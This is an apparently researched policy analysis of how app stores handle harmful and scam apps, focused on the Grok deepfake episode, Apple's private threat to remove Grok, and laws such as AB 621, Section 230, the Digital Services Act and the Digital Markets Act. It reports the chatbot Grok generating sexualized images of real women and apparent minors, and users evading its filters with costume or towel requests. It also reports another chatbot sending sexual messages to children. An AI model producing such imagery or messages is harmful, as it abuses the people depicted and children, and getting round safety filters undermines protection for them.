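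AI coding tools are the likely cause of the surge in new apps, but this is unproven. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* noted that the surge began around the release of Claude Opus 4.5, a model that set off a boom in AI coding. The article cites a lower growth figure of 60% from Appfigures. Updates still make up most of what Apple reviews, so its total review workload has grown less than the number of new apps.

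These counts don't show how many of the new apps are copies or scams. If the share stayed the same, the number of scam apps submitted would have nearly doubled along with total submissions. The share may well have risen, because easier coding matters more to someone who expects each app to be removed than to a developer who plans to maintain one for years. The dating studio used Claude to build its apps as well as to run the characters in them. Check Point thought O-PCOPRO's app and websites came from reusable templates, which would let the operators relaunch under a new name and in another language with little work.

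## Whether a store can remove a popular chatbot such as Grok

When Apple removes a fake trading app, only the fraudsters lose anything, but removing Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would affect many people who do nothing wrong with it. They use it to look things up, check facts and argue about politics, both in its own app and inside X, the social network Musk also owns. But in the winter of 2025–26, other users had it make sexualized pictures of real women and children. According to The New York Times (2026), Grok made more of these pictures in a few days than other websites had in their collections of sexualized deepfakes.

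### The images and the senators' letter

In December 2025, xAI added image editing to Grok on X. A user could reply to a photo of a woman and ask Grok to show her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that spreading a fake nude used to require a tool, a photo, a private place to make the picture and a website to post it on, but on X it took only one public reply.

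In a letter dated January 9, 2026, Senators Ron Wyden, Ben Ray Luján and Edward Markey asked the chief executives of Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores "until X's policy violations are addressed" (Reuters, *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off*, 2026). The letter relied on the stores' own rules. In a passage that the technology blogger Gruber (2026) reproduced, the senators noted that Google threatens "immediate removal from Google Play" over content that exploits children, and that Apple bars content that is "just plain creepy".

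Senator Ron Wyden's office noted in *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X* that the two companies had quickly removed apps for lawfully reporting immigration enforcement after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security. The senators also warned that doing nothing would undermine the companies' claims, "in public and in court", that their stores are safer than direct downloads.

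Both apps stayed in both stores, and X changed the product instead. On January 9 it limited Grok's image-making on X to paying subscribers. On January 14 it announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing photos of real people into revealing clothes. According to DW, these applied to subscribers too. X also blocked pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The block covered the Grok account on X and the version of Grok built into X, but not Grok's separate app or website.

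### What researchers counted

The nonprofit AI Forensics examined about 20,000 images that Grok posted between December 25 and January 1. In *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), it reported that 53% showed people in minimal attire and 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made between December 29 and January 9. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis classed 65% of the sample as sexualized, which implies about 3 million sexualized images overall. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children, or about 100 in the sample. The New York Times more cautiously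 estimated that at least 41% of posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized images of women.

These figures count pictures rather than victims, and they don't show whether the people pictured consented. They could include pictures of users who asked Grok to show them in swimwear.

AI Forensics measured the same thing before and after X's first changes. In *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), it found that the share of pictures showing minimal attire had fallen below 10% by January 13–14. The number of such pictures probably fell even further, because verified users had made only 22% of the images before the paywall, according to AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated*. If those users had carried on as before and everyone else had stopped, X would have had 78% fewer images overall and, given the lower share, about 96% fewer minimal-attire pictures. The true fall was probably smaller, since some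 people may have subscribed to get the feature back.

Fontana and colleagues then studied what Grok still produced. Using ten accounts, they collected about 2 million public Grok conversations on X between February 19 and March 27, including 51,477 in which Grok made an image. An AI model screened the 50,041 whose pictures were still available, and a person checked the 2,643 it flagged. In 1,526 conversations, or 3.05% of those screened, a user asked for a sexualized picture of a real person and Grok complied. The rate is 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

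CCDH counted every sexualized image, while the later study counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled, so the difference between 65% and 3% doesn't show a decline. Because the later study began after X's changes, it also can't show whether the rate of such requests had risen or fallen.

About 60% of the 1,526 conversations involved making someone's clothes more revealing, 54% a sexualized outfit such as a bunny suit, and 42% removing clothes or adding nudity. Many involved more than one of these. A filter that looks only for nudity would allow many of these pictures.

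A few users were also responsible for much of the abuse. The 170 people with more than one case requested 56% of the pictures. If X had suspended each of them after their first case, it would have prevented about 690 cases, or 45% of the total, provided they didn't return with new accounts.

### Apple's private warning

Apple didn't comment publicly on Grok in January. It did reply to the senators on January 30, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. In April, MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) reported that NBC News had obtained the reply.

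9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* quoted the letter. Apple contacted the developers of X and Grok after it received complaints and saw news coverage. It found that both apps breached its guidelines and asked for a plan to improve moderation. Apple rejected the first update because the "changes didn't go far enough". After a second attempt, it decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok had not. Apple rejected Grok's update and warned that without further changes "the app could be removed from the App Store". After more changes, Apple judged Grok "substantially improved" and approved it.

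This is Apple's own account, written to senators who were accusing it of doing too little, but outside evidence supports one detail. In mid-January, AI Forensics found that Grok's pictures on X had become tamer, while its app and website could still produce far more explicit ones. This fits Apple's decision to accept X and reject Grok.

It is less clear how much of the improvement Apple caused. MacRumors says Apple instigated the changes, but governments were pressing X in the same weeks. Indonesia blocked Grok, and India ordered X to remove unlawful content and review how Grok worked, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. X blocked bikini pictures only where they were illegal, which looks like a response to governments, since Apple's rules don't depend on local law in that way.

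Rejecting an update was also a weak penalty, because new users could still download the earlier version. Only the threat of removal put xAI's access to new iPhone customers at risk.

The problem continued after Apple approved the update. The OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026), dated four days after Apple's letter, records a Reuters investigation that found Grok still making such images. In April, NBC News reported dozens of new cases from the previous month. It found that far fewer images were appearing than in January, but some users had got around the limits by asking for towels, sports bras or bunny costumes. X replied that it prohibited explicit deepfakes and that xAI used prompt filters, monitoring and frequent model updates to prevent them. Apple's standard, "substantially improved", has no numerical threshold, so outsiders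 can't tell whether Grok still meets it.

### The web version

Grok's image model runs on xAI's servers, so xAI could fix the app and Grok.com at the same time, or fix only the version that Apple reviews. Apple has no say over websites people open in a browser.

Most of the evidence on Grok.com is discouraging. Euronews (2026) reported that AI Forensics analysed 2,000 Grok conversations on January 19 and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, though this doesn't show how many depicted real people. In June, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an elected American politician on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). xAI was therefore still hosting such pictures five months after it announced restrictions, though some could have been made before then. Guides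 to getting around the restrictions were also circulating publicly.

A better test would be to send identical requests to the app and the website after Apple's approval. Without that test, it is unknown whether Apple's threat changed what people could make on Grok.com.

Legal pressure applies to Grok's website as well as its app. Clubic reported that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, estimated the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing. In November, two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies, according to AP's *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

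### Would a small developer have got the same patience?

Apple seems to have treated Grok more leniently than the two nudify apps it removed in January and later restored. Those apps were out of the store while their developers worked on a fix, but Grok stayed available even though Apple had twice rejected xAI's changes. In August, Apple pulled two more apps, Kromix and MaskAI, and iGeeksBlog's *Apple pulls an AI “nudify” app after Meta ran ads for it* contrasted this with Apple's warning to xAI.

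Campaigners suspect that the stores have a financial motive for keeping Grok. EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined a coalition that accused both stores of "driving and profiting from the deepfake abuse epidemic", with Grok as its main example. After X began requiring a subscription to make images, Apple stood to earn a commission from anyone who subscribed through the iPhone app. In April, the Tech Transparency Project found that Grok was the first result in several of its searches for nudify apps.

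The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Apple also gave some small developers warnings in January, and because MaskAI let users put people into sexual scenes, while most uses of Grok are harmless. Apple has also removed popular apps. In October 2025 it took down Tea and TeaOnHer, two dating-related apps, over moderation and privacy failures, although both stayed on Google Play, according to MacRumors (2025).

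Talkie is a closer comparison. The app offers AI companions, often with romantic undertones. It had about 11 million monthly users in October 2026, according to Reuters' *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026). In November, Apple removed it worldwide after journalists reported that its characters had sent sexual messages to children. IANS's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026) reported that Apple acted after the journalists asked it for comment. Google Play still listed Talkie that Tuesday.

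So Apple will remove a chatbot that millions of people use. Apple may have been more patient with Grok because Grok has a wider range of lawful uses, because Musk has political influence, or because xAI was already suing Apple for allegedly favouring ChatGPT. These explanations are hard to separate without a case in which a little-known company's general assistant did what Grok did.

Apple's defenders can argue that the private threat worked better than removal would have. xAI changed Grok for both new and existing users, and people who used it for ordinary purposes kept the app. Removal would have stopped new downloads, but installed copies and the website would still have worked. This is a good argument for trying a warning first, but a weaker defence of what Apple did after the first fix failed, because the senators had asked only for a suspension, which xAI could have ended by fixing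 Grok.

For the Willingness premise, the case shows that Apple will confront a powerful developer once the press and public have complained. It doesn't show that Apple will act before then, or that it will carry out its threat. There is less evidence about Google, which has published no comparable account of what it did. Sherman noted in December that both stores still carried Grok.

### What should trigger removal

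Apple's rule against apps "used primarily for" abuse favours general assistants such as Grok. In the sample that Fontana and colleagues collected, 3% of the Grok conversations with an image were abusive, but these made up only 0.07% of all Grok conversations. Only 2.5% of the conversations included an image by Grok, so Grok would have complied with the rule even if every one of those images had been abusive.

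The table applies five possible thresholds to Grok and to a small nudify app that makes 2,000 pictures a year. It uses CCDH's sexualized images as a rough stand-in for abusive ones, and the 10,000 figure is only an illustration.

| Remove the app if | Grok on X, early January | Grok on X, February–March | Small nudify app |
|---|---|---|---|
| it makes any abusive image | remove | remove | remove |
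| most of its images are abusive | remove | keep | remove |
| most of its uses are abusive | keep | keep | remove |
| it makes over 10,000 abusive images a year | remove | remove | keep |
| its developer misses a deadline to fix it | depends on the deadline | depends on the target | remove, as a fix would end the business |

The first threshold would remove almost every image generator, because every filter sometimes fails. It is easier to defend for sexual images of children, where even a few cases are very serious. The fourth threshold reflects the number of victims. Grok would have exceeded it in the spring too, since the 1,526 cases in the sample alone amount to about 15,000 a year. But this threshold would leave the small nudify app in the store, and a store can't see how many pictures an app makes.

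A deadline is the most workable of the five for a general assistant, because the store judges the developer on something the developer controls. Apple handled Grok in a similar way but published neither a target nor a date. It could have required Grok to refuse 95% of a set of test requests within two weeks, then repeated the test every month. Apple would have to include indirect requests, such as a costume swap, and keep changing the set so that xAI couldn't tune its filter to known prompts.

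Other grounds for removal don't depend on how often a chatbot produces harmful output. Regulators who wanted DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, removed from the stores objected to how it handled personal data. The attorneys general suing over Grok allege that xAI built its "spicy mode" to produce nudity, and Apple's guidelines ban pornography whether or not the person shown is real. If the iPhone app offered that mode, Apple could have required xAI to remove the mode without measuring how often it produced nudity.

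Apple could also have required xAI to restrict only the harmful feature. The flood of images on X followed one feature that xAI had added in December and could switch off on its servers. Apple could have told xAI to stop Grok from editing photos of people until the filter worked, and removed the app only if xAI refused. People making harmless edits would have lost that feature for a while, but everyone would have kept the chatbot.

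To check whether a fix works, Apple would need better data than researchers have been able to get. In late 2025, X turned down a formal request from Fontana and colleagues for data to study Grok's risks, so they collected conversations through ten accounts of their own. Apple could make regular figures on image requests and refusals a condition of staying in the App Store.

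## What the law requires of app stores

Apple threatened to remove Grok under its own rules, and American law probably didn't require it to. How much the law should pressure Apple and Google depends partly on what they gain and lose when a harmful app stays in their stores.

### Who earns and who pays

The stores earn a commission on a harmful app's sales, and they can also earn from ads for it. The Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) found that both stores served ads for nudify apps to the accounts of its fictional 13-year-old. A nudify app harms the person in the picture, but the store loses money only if that harm leads to a fine, a lawsuit or bad press. A store that considers only its own finances will therefore do too little about harmful apps.

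Strict liability could lead a store to remove too many lawful apps. If Apple wrongly removes a photo editor, Apple loses its 15–30% commission, the developer loses the rest of the sales, and users lose the tool. Suppose the editor sells $10,000 of image credits a year, which earns the store $1,500 at the reduced 15% rate. If the store expects a $25,000 penalty for keeping an illegal app, it saves money by removing the editor whenever it thinks there is more than a 6% chance that the editor is illegal. It would therefore remove the editor even if it believed the editor was 90% likely to be lawful. A free app earns the store no commission, so even a slight suspicion would be enough for the store to remove it.

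The academic audit of face-swap apps suggests that a store could usually find out whether an app makes nudes with a few dollars of testing. A good law would therefore make testing an app cheaper for the store than ignoring it or deleting it on suspicion.

### San Francisco's letters

On July 16, 2026, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent cease-and-desist letters to Apple and Google. He named eight apps in the App Store and five on Google Play. Chiu wanted the companies to remove the apps, stop processing payments for the developers, and check regularly for replacements. According to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026), the companies had 28 days to explain how they would comply.

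The apps were mostly advertised as face swappers. 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*, which relays WIRED's reporting, describes one with more than a million downloads whose website offered image styles such as "bikini queen curvy". Another app's homepage advertised "free and uncensored" videos.

Chiu relied on the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), or AB 621, which he had sponsored. Since 2019, California has let people sue those who make and disclose sexual deepfakes of them. In a letter quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Deepfake pornography* (2025), Chiu complained that the 2019 law did not cover the companies that keep deepfake services running, which could "profit off deepfake pornography with impunity". AB 621 extended liability to anyone who knowingly facilitates, or recklessly aids or abets, the creation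 and disclosure of these images.

AB 621 can reach a store in four steps:

1. A person shown in a deepfake, or a public prosecutor, sends the store evidence that its services keep a "deepfake pornography service" running.
2. The store has 30 days to take "all necessary steps" to stop providing those services, unless a court allows more time for a police investigation.
3. If it doesn't, the court presumes that it knowingly facilitated or recklessly aided the abuse.
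4. A prosecutor can then seek $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the store acted with malice, without proving that anyone suffered actual harm.

The people in the pictures can also sue for statutory damages of up to $50,000, or $250,000 if there was malice. A service can't avoid liability by posting a notice that forbids users to make nudes without consent. Several of the unsafe face-swap apps in the academic audit had such a notice.

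The presumption applies only to a website, app or other service whose "primary purpose" is making sexually explicit deepfakes. An app that promises "uncensored" videos might meet this test. A mainstream face swapper with a missing filter probably wouldn't, and Chiu would have to use the general ban on aiding instead. That ban applies only if somebody both created an explicit deepfake and disclosed it to the public. A user who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it on their phone has arguably not disclosed it. AB 621 is therefore weaker against the popular dual-use apps that earn the stores the most than against blatant apps, which earn them very little.

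The size of the penalty is also unclear, because AB 621 doesn't define a violation. If each app counts as one, Apple would owe $200,000 for its eight apps, a trivial amount for the company. If each sale of image credits counts, Apple would owe $25 million for a single app with 1,000 sales.

Apple and Google both acted quickly. Google told reporters that it had removed all five of the apps from its store. Apple had removed three of its eight, was closing those developers' accounts, and had told the developers of four others to fix violations or face removal, leaving one unaccounted for. Both companies pointed out that their rules already banned such apps.

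No lawsuit seems to have followed. On December 3, Sherman listed the letters among recent enforcement efforts but mentioned no case against either store, and was still urging state attorneys general to bring one. So far, the attorneys general have mainly pursued other companies. In August 2025, 47 of them wrote to search and payment companies about deepfake pornography (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta to Companies*, 2025). In May 2026, EPIC joined a coalition of 55 civil society groups that asked the attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google as well (EPIC, 2026).

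### Does Section 230 protect payments?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Courts have often applied it to app stores. Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws, and AB 621 expressly exempts any conduct that Section 230 protects. If Section 230 covers what Apple and Google do for nudify apps, Chiu has no case against them under AB 621.

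Chiu tries to get around Section 230 by focusing on the payments that Apple and Google collect from an app's customers and the share they keep, as Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* (2026) explains. If a court treats that as selling rather than publishing, Section 230 might not apply.

The closest test of this theory is a long-running set of lawsuits over "social casino" apps. Players want back the money they spent on virtual chips, which they used in simulated slot machines and could never cash out. They say the games broke state gambling laws and that Apple, Google and Meta are liable for processing the payments. On September 30, 2025, federal judge Edward Davila ruled that the companies did not act as publishers when they processed payments (China Daily, 2025).

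Apple (2026) has asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reverse that ruling. It argues that a book publisher also collects the customer's money, keeps a cut and passes the rest to the author, so holding Apple liable for doing this would mean holding it liable for publishing. It also argues that the same payment would be legal for a newspaper subscription, so Apple could identify illegal payments only by monitoring what every developer sells. Finally, it says it shouldn't be liable for how some developers use payment tools that it provides to all of them.

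EPIC supports the players. EPIC's *In re* argues that Section 230 blocks a claim only if it would force a company to monitor and remove other people's content, and that duty comes from the company's role as a publisher. EPIC says Congress wanted to spare websites from choosing between deleting everything risky, deleting nothing and no longer hosting other people's content. On this view, Section 230 doesn't block a claim against a marketplace for selling illegal products, because the duty comes from selling.

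AB 621 suits EPIC's argument better than the gambling laws do. The prosecutor tells the store which app is the problem, so the store doesn't have to search for it. The store could also stop processing payments without changing anyone's content. But buying image credits is illegal only because of the images the app then makes, so Apple can repeat its main argument almost word for word. Chiu may not gain much by showing that the stores knew about the apps, since courts have generally applied Section 230 even to websites that knew about unlawful posts. His demand for regular reviews is the part of the letters most open to legal challenge, because it would require the stores to monitor apps.

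Davila also dismissed most of the players' claims for a different reason. According to Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Shed Bulk of Claims Over Casino App Commissions* (2025), most states' laws on recovering gambling losses don't apply to the tech companies. A claim that survives Section 230 still fails if the state law covers only the person who ran the game. AB 621 avoids this problem because it covers companies that provide services to the wrongdoer.

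Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reported that users sued Google for advertising Google Play as safe while it carried fake cryptocurrency apps. A federal judge in California also ruled for the store, finding that Section 230 barred the claims, though the users may amend and refile them. Victims of fake trading apps like O-PCOPRO pay outside the store, which may be what distinguishes this case from the casino cases. A legal theory based on payments would therefore not help many of the people who lose the most to scam apps.

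Liability based only on payment processing would also miss many nudify apps. In the academic audit, 48 of the 109 unsafe face-swap apps didn't charge for face swapping. Developers in the US can take payment on their own websites, so a store could avoid liability by letting them collect the money there while keeping the app listed.

A ruling on procedure may put more pressure on the stores than Davila's ruling does. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided that a company can't immediately appeal when a judge rejects its Section 230 defence (Cope, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). Apple could appeal in the casino case only because Davila gave special permission. In future federal cases in the western states, a store that loses the argument early may have to go through a long, expensive lawsuit before it can appeal, which gives it a reason to settle.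 Cope, who writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thinks this will hurt small websites as well as large ones.

### Removing pictures on request

The main US federal law on fake nudes, the Take It Down Act of 2025, barely applies to app stores. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI fakes. It also requires platforms to let people report such images and to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had until May 19, 2026 to set up this process, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements.

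The removal duty mostly applies to services whose main purpose is to host users' own content, such as social networks. A store mostly offers developers' software, so it probably falls outside this definition. Even if a court disagreed, the store would only have to remove pictures. A woman who found a fake nude of herself among an app's screenshots could ask the store to remove it, but she couldn't use the Act to have the app removed.

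The Act doesn't help much against the app itself either, because there is nothing to take down until a user posts the picture. It works better against the pictures that Grok posted on X, which is clearly a forum for users' content.

### The EU's notices and risk duties

The EU's Digital Services Act, which is separate from the Digital Markets Act and its competition duties, asks more of the stores. In 2023 the European Commission designated the App Store and Google Play as "very large online platforms", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Both stores now have several duties:

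- They must let anyone report illegal content and must decide on each report carefully and without undue delay.
- They must give a developer reasons for removing an app, and a free way to complain.
- They must collect developers' identity and contact details if the developers trade with EU consumers.
- They must assess the risks their service creates at least once a year, including the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to children, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks.

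The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules. A store isn't liable for an illegal app it doesn't know about. A report that makes the illegality obvious counts as knowledge, and the store must then act quickly to keep its protection. National governments can't order a store to monitor everything it carries.

"Illegal content" here covers products and services that break EU or national law, so an app can qualify because of how it handles data. In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to stop unlawfully sending German users' data to China or to withdraw its apps from the German stores. DeepSeek did neither, so in June Kamp reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content.

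The report required the two companies to make a decision but left the outcome to them. Google said it was reviewing the notice, and neither company announced a removal in the weeks that followed. Under the Digital Services Act, a report gives a store knowledge of illegal content only if a careful company could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Judging whether a transfer of data to China is lawful requires such an examination. A report that included a nude picture made by a face swapper would be much easier for a store to judge.

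Direct pressure on DeepSeek had worked faster. In January 2025 its app disappeared from both stores in Italy after the Italian data protection authority questioned the company. In February the company paused downloads in South Korea while it dealt with privacy complaints, though people who already had the app could keep using it. Downloads resumed in April.

The risk duties may matter more for nudify apps than individual reports do, because they apply to the whole store. In October 2025 the Commission formally asked Apple and Google how they manage the risk that users will download harmful apps, including nudify apps, and how they apply age ratings. A store that never tests its image apps would struggle to show that it had assessed this risk. But the law largely lets the store choose its measures, so either blocking searches for "nudify" or testing random image apps once a year could count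 as a response.

### Do the tool bans reach a store?

Minnesota's ban applies to whoever owns or controls the service that nudifies a picture. Apple and Google own the store, but the developer owns the app and usually the server that makes the picture, so the ban probably doesn't reach a store that only lists the app. A prosecutor could argue that Apple "controls" an iPhone app because it can remove the app or disable installed copies. That argument would be weak, and Apple would also raise Section 230 as a defense, because the ban is a state law.

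The law in England and Wales is less clear, because the offence there includes supplying a generator of fake intimate images. A store that gives a customer a copy of an app does seem to supply it in the ordinary sense of the word. It is harder to say whether the store supplies the app "for use as" such a generator. A store that lists a face swapper among thousands of photo apps doesn't, or at least not knowingly. If police told a store that an app existed only to make fake nudes and the store kept selling it, the case against it would be much stronger.

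In both places, therefore, the target in practice is the developer. Many developers are abroad, so a prosecutor in Minnesota may have little hope of collecting a fine from them. That difficulty is Kraakman's first condition for turning to a third party.

### Age checks

Several states have passed laws to make app stores find out how old their users are. Utah passed the first in March 2025, and Texas passed a similar one two months later. California passed a less strict one in October 2025, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

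| | Texas and Utah | California |
|---|---|---|
| How the store learns a user's age | it must verify the age | whoever sets up the device states it |
| Parental consent | before a minor downloads an app or buys anything in it | not required |
| What the app's developer receives | the user's age group and whether a parent consented | the user's age group |

All three laws use the same age groups: under 13, 13–15, 16–17, and 18 or over. California's law covers operating systems as well as stores, and an app can request the age signal when a user downloads or opens it. A developer who receives the signal can no longer claim not to know that a user is a child.

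In December 2025 a federal judge blocked the Texas law shortly before it was due to start, comparing it to a law requiring every bookshop to check customers' ages at the door. In May 2026 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, paused that order because it thought Texas would probably win, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Unblocks Texas App Age-Check Law During Appeal*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, then asked the Supreme Court to block the law, arguing that it was unconstitutional and too burdensome for the group's members, according to Law360's *Tech Group Urges High Court To Block Texas App Store Law*.

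On July 6 the Supreme Court declined to block Texas from enforcing its app age verification law (ABC News, *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law*, 2026). Texas can therefore enforce the law while the case continues (Cobler and Nguyen, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*, 2026). The decision doesn't mean that the justices found the law constitutional.

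In May 2025, Senator Mike Lee and Representative John James introduced the App Store Accountability Act, which would set up a system like Utah's nationwide. A competing bill, the Parents Over Platforms Act, would divide the work between stores and developers. In October 2026, the Tech Transparency Project described members of Congress as still seeking age verification by the stores. In November, senators warned Apple and other companies to crack down on nudify apps or face action by Congress, according to AppleInsider's *Senators turn up the pressure on Apple* (2026).

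Critics object on free-speech grounds that these laws cover every app, including those for news, religion and politics. A 16-year-old in Texas now needs a parent's permission to download a Bible or newspaper app. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Texas to require age checks on pornographic websites, but that law was aimed at sexual material that states may keep from children. Supporters reply that children already need a parent's help for many contracts, and that installing an app usually means accepting one.

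Critics object on privacy grounds that adults also have to prove their age, even to install a weather app. Apple complained in 2025 that the Texas law would make it collect sensitive personal information for every download. The law also requires app stores to send a child's age group to developers. This helps honest developers switch off adult features, but it would also tell the operator of a disguised nudify app which of its users are children. California's approach collects less information because nobody has to show an identity document, but a child who sets up their own phone can lie about their age.

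### A correct age and a wrong rating

Even a perfect age check can't keep a 13-year-old from downloading a nudify app that its developer has rated suitable for 13-year-olds. In a Tech Transparency Project test, a fictional boy could download dozens of such apps, although both stores had his correct age.

Parental consent doesn't fix wrong age ratings. A parent in Texas has to approve a child's download of a face swapper, but the store shows them the same rating, along with a cheerful description that doesn't mention nudity. The parent may approve with more confidence than before because the state now requires the check. The Tech Transparency Project similarly thought existing parental controls could fail "even the most vigilant parent". It also noticed that neither company required or even suggested parental controls when the project set up the accounts. The new laws should at least change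 that by making parental consent the default.

Texas requires developers to rate their apps, so a developer who lies could be penalized. That won't help when developers don't know what their app can do. Stores could test an app before accepting a low rating, particularly if it edits pictures of people. Without such tests, an age check mainly stops children from downloading apps that developers have rated accurately.

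An age check also protects the app's user, but in many cases the person harmed is someone else. A boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate harms her, and if he were 18, the store would verify his age and give him the app.

### Comparing the routes

The table compares the routes by what each requires a store to do about a nudify app and how likely the store is to remove or block lawful apps as a result.

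| Route | What starts it | What the store must do | Risk to lawful apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 621 | evidence from a victim or prosecutor | stop serving the app within 30 days | high for small photo apps |
| Take It Down Act | a victim's request | at most, remove a picture | very low |
| Digital Services Act reports | a report from anyone | decide, and give the developer reasons | moderate, since developers can complain |
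| Digital Services Act risk duties | at least a yearly assessment | find and reduce risks across the store | depends on the measures it picks |
| Minnesota and English tool bans | a case by the authorities | probably nothing until it knows about the app | low unless courts extend them to stores |
| Texas and Utah age checks | an account, download or purchase | verify age and get a parent's consent | removes no apps, but blocks minors from lawful ones |

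AB 621 gives stores the strongest incentive to act on a particular app, but it is also the easiest law to misuse. Anyone who reports an app has to supply evidence, and the "primary purpose" test in theory protects ordinary photo editors. But the developer has no right to be heard before the store drops the app, and a store won't risk $25,000 to defend a developer worth $1,500 a year to it. TechNet, an industry group, opposed the bill over this mechanism even after winning clearer rules on what a valid notice must contain.

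The Digital Services Act handles this better, because a developer who loses an app is told why and can complain. A US state could copy that without weakening AB 621. It could let a store suspend an app's payments while the developer replies, and treat a store as having acted responsibly if it tested the app and kept the results.

No American law in force clearly requires a store to test its image apps, even though the audits suggest that nudify apps get through mainly because stores don't test them. Chiu asked for regular reviews, but that demand could fail under Section 230. The EU's risk duties come closest to requiring tests, and the Commission could ask each store what share of its face-swap apps would make a nude image.

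## Installing apps from outside the official store

The EU's Digital Services Act pushes Apple and Google to find harmful apps in their stores, while the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) makes it easier for people to get apps without those stores. Article 6(4) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper (a very large platform) that runs an operating system to let people install apps and app stores from other companies. Android already allowed this. Apple had to build it for the iPhone, and since March 2024 people in the EU have been able to install apps from other companies' app stores, known as alternative marketplaces.

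An app that Apple removes from the App Store may be available through other channels, at least in Europe, depending on the checks Apple may still run on apps it doesn't sell.

### What Article 6(4) lets Apple block

Article 6(4) has two exceptions. A gatekeeper may take measures to stop outside apps and stores from endangering "the integrity of the hardware or operating system". It may also offer settings that help users protect their own security, as long as these aren't switched on by default. Both must be "strictly necessary and proportionate", and the gatekeeper has to justify them.

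Malware clearly fits the first exception, but a nudify app doesn't, because it doesn't damage the phone. The second exception doesn't help much either, because it covers protections that users choose for themselves, and someone who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate won't choose one.

The law could arguably be read as giving Apple more discretion. Article 8 tells gatekeepers to carry out their duties in line with other laws, including those on consumer protection and product safety, and a court seems unlikely to order Apple to help distribute an illegal app. But Article 6(4) spells out its exceptions, and harmful content isn't among them. If Apple could refuse any app it considered harmful, it could apply the whole App Store rulebook to its competitors, and the right to install from elsewhere would mean little. Article 10 of the DMA also lets the Commission exempt a gatekeeper from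 a duty on grounds of public health or public security, which suggests that the drafters didn't want Apple to weigh wider social harms on its own.

The narrow reading seems stronger for lawful apps that Apple dislikes. Apple has a better case for refusing an app that is plainly illegal where it is offered.

### Japan, Brazil, the UK and the US

Japan's smartphone law took full effect on December 18, 2025. Like the EU's Digital Markets Act, it makes Apple allow other companies' stores on iPhones, but its exceptions are wider. Apple and Google may restrict outside apps if this is necessary for cybersecurity or to protect users' personal information or young people, and no less restrictive measure would work. So Apple could plausibly refuse an unfiltered nudify app in Japan on a ground that Article 6(4) of the EU act doesn't offer. Apple hadn't used that freedom by April 2026, when its guidelines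 applied the same reduced set of rules to outside apps in Japan and the EU.

Brazil's competition authority obtained a similar opening through a settlement with Apple. In June 2026, Apple stopped naming the EU and Japan in its guidelines as the places with alternative distribution and began referring to "some markets and certain platforms", according to ConductAtlas' *Apple App Store Review Guidelines* (2026).

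UK law could produce the same result. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority gave Apple and Google "strategic market status", which lets it set rules for their conduct. Its first steps, in early 2026, concerned how fairly the two companies review and rank apps, and did not require Apple to allow other app stores.

American courts have treated the iPhone and Android differently in two cases that Epic Games brought. In 2021 a federal judge rejected Epic's claim that Apple had to allow other app stores on the iPhone, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. But Epic won the right for developers to link to their own websites. The part of the case that the Supreme Court will hear in January 2027 concerns Apple's fee on those links, so the Court's ruling cannot bring other app stores to American iPhones.

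Epic won a jury verdict against Google in 2023. Judge James Donato then ordered Google to let people download rival stores from Google Play and to let those stores offer Play's apps, and the appeals court upheld the order in July 2025. Epic and Google later agreed on a different arrangement and extended it worldwide in March 2026. Under it, rival stores that meet certain quality and safety standards can register with Google for a simpler installation process. Google said it would start this outside the US because the US part needed court approval.

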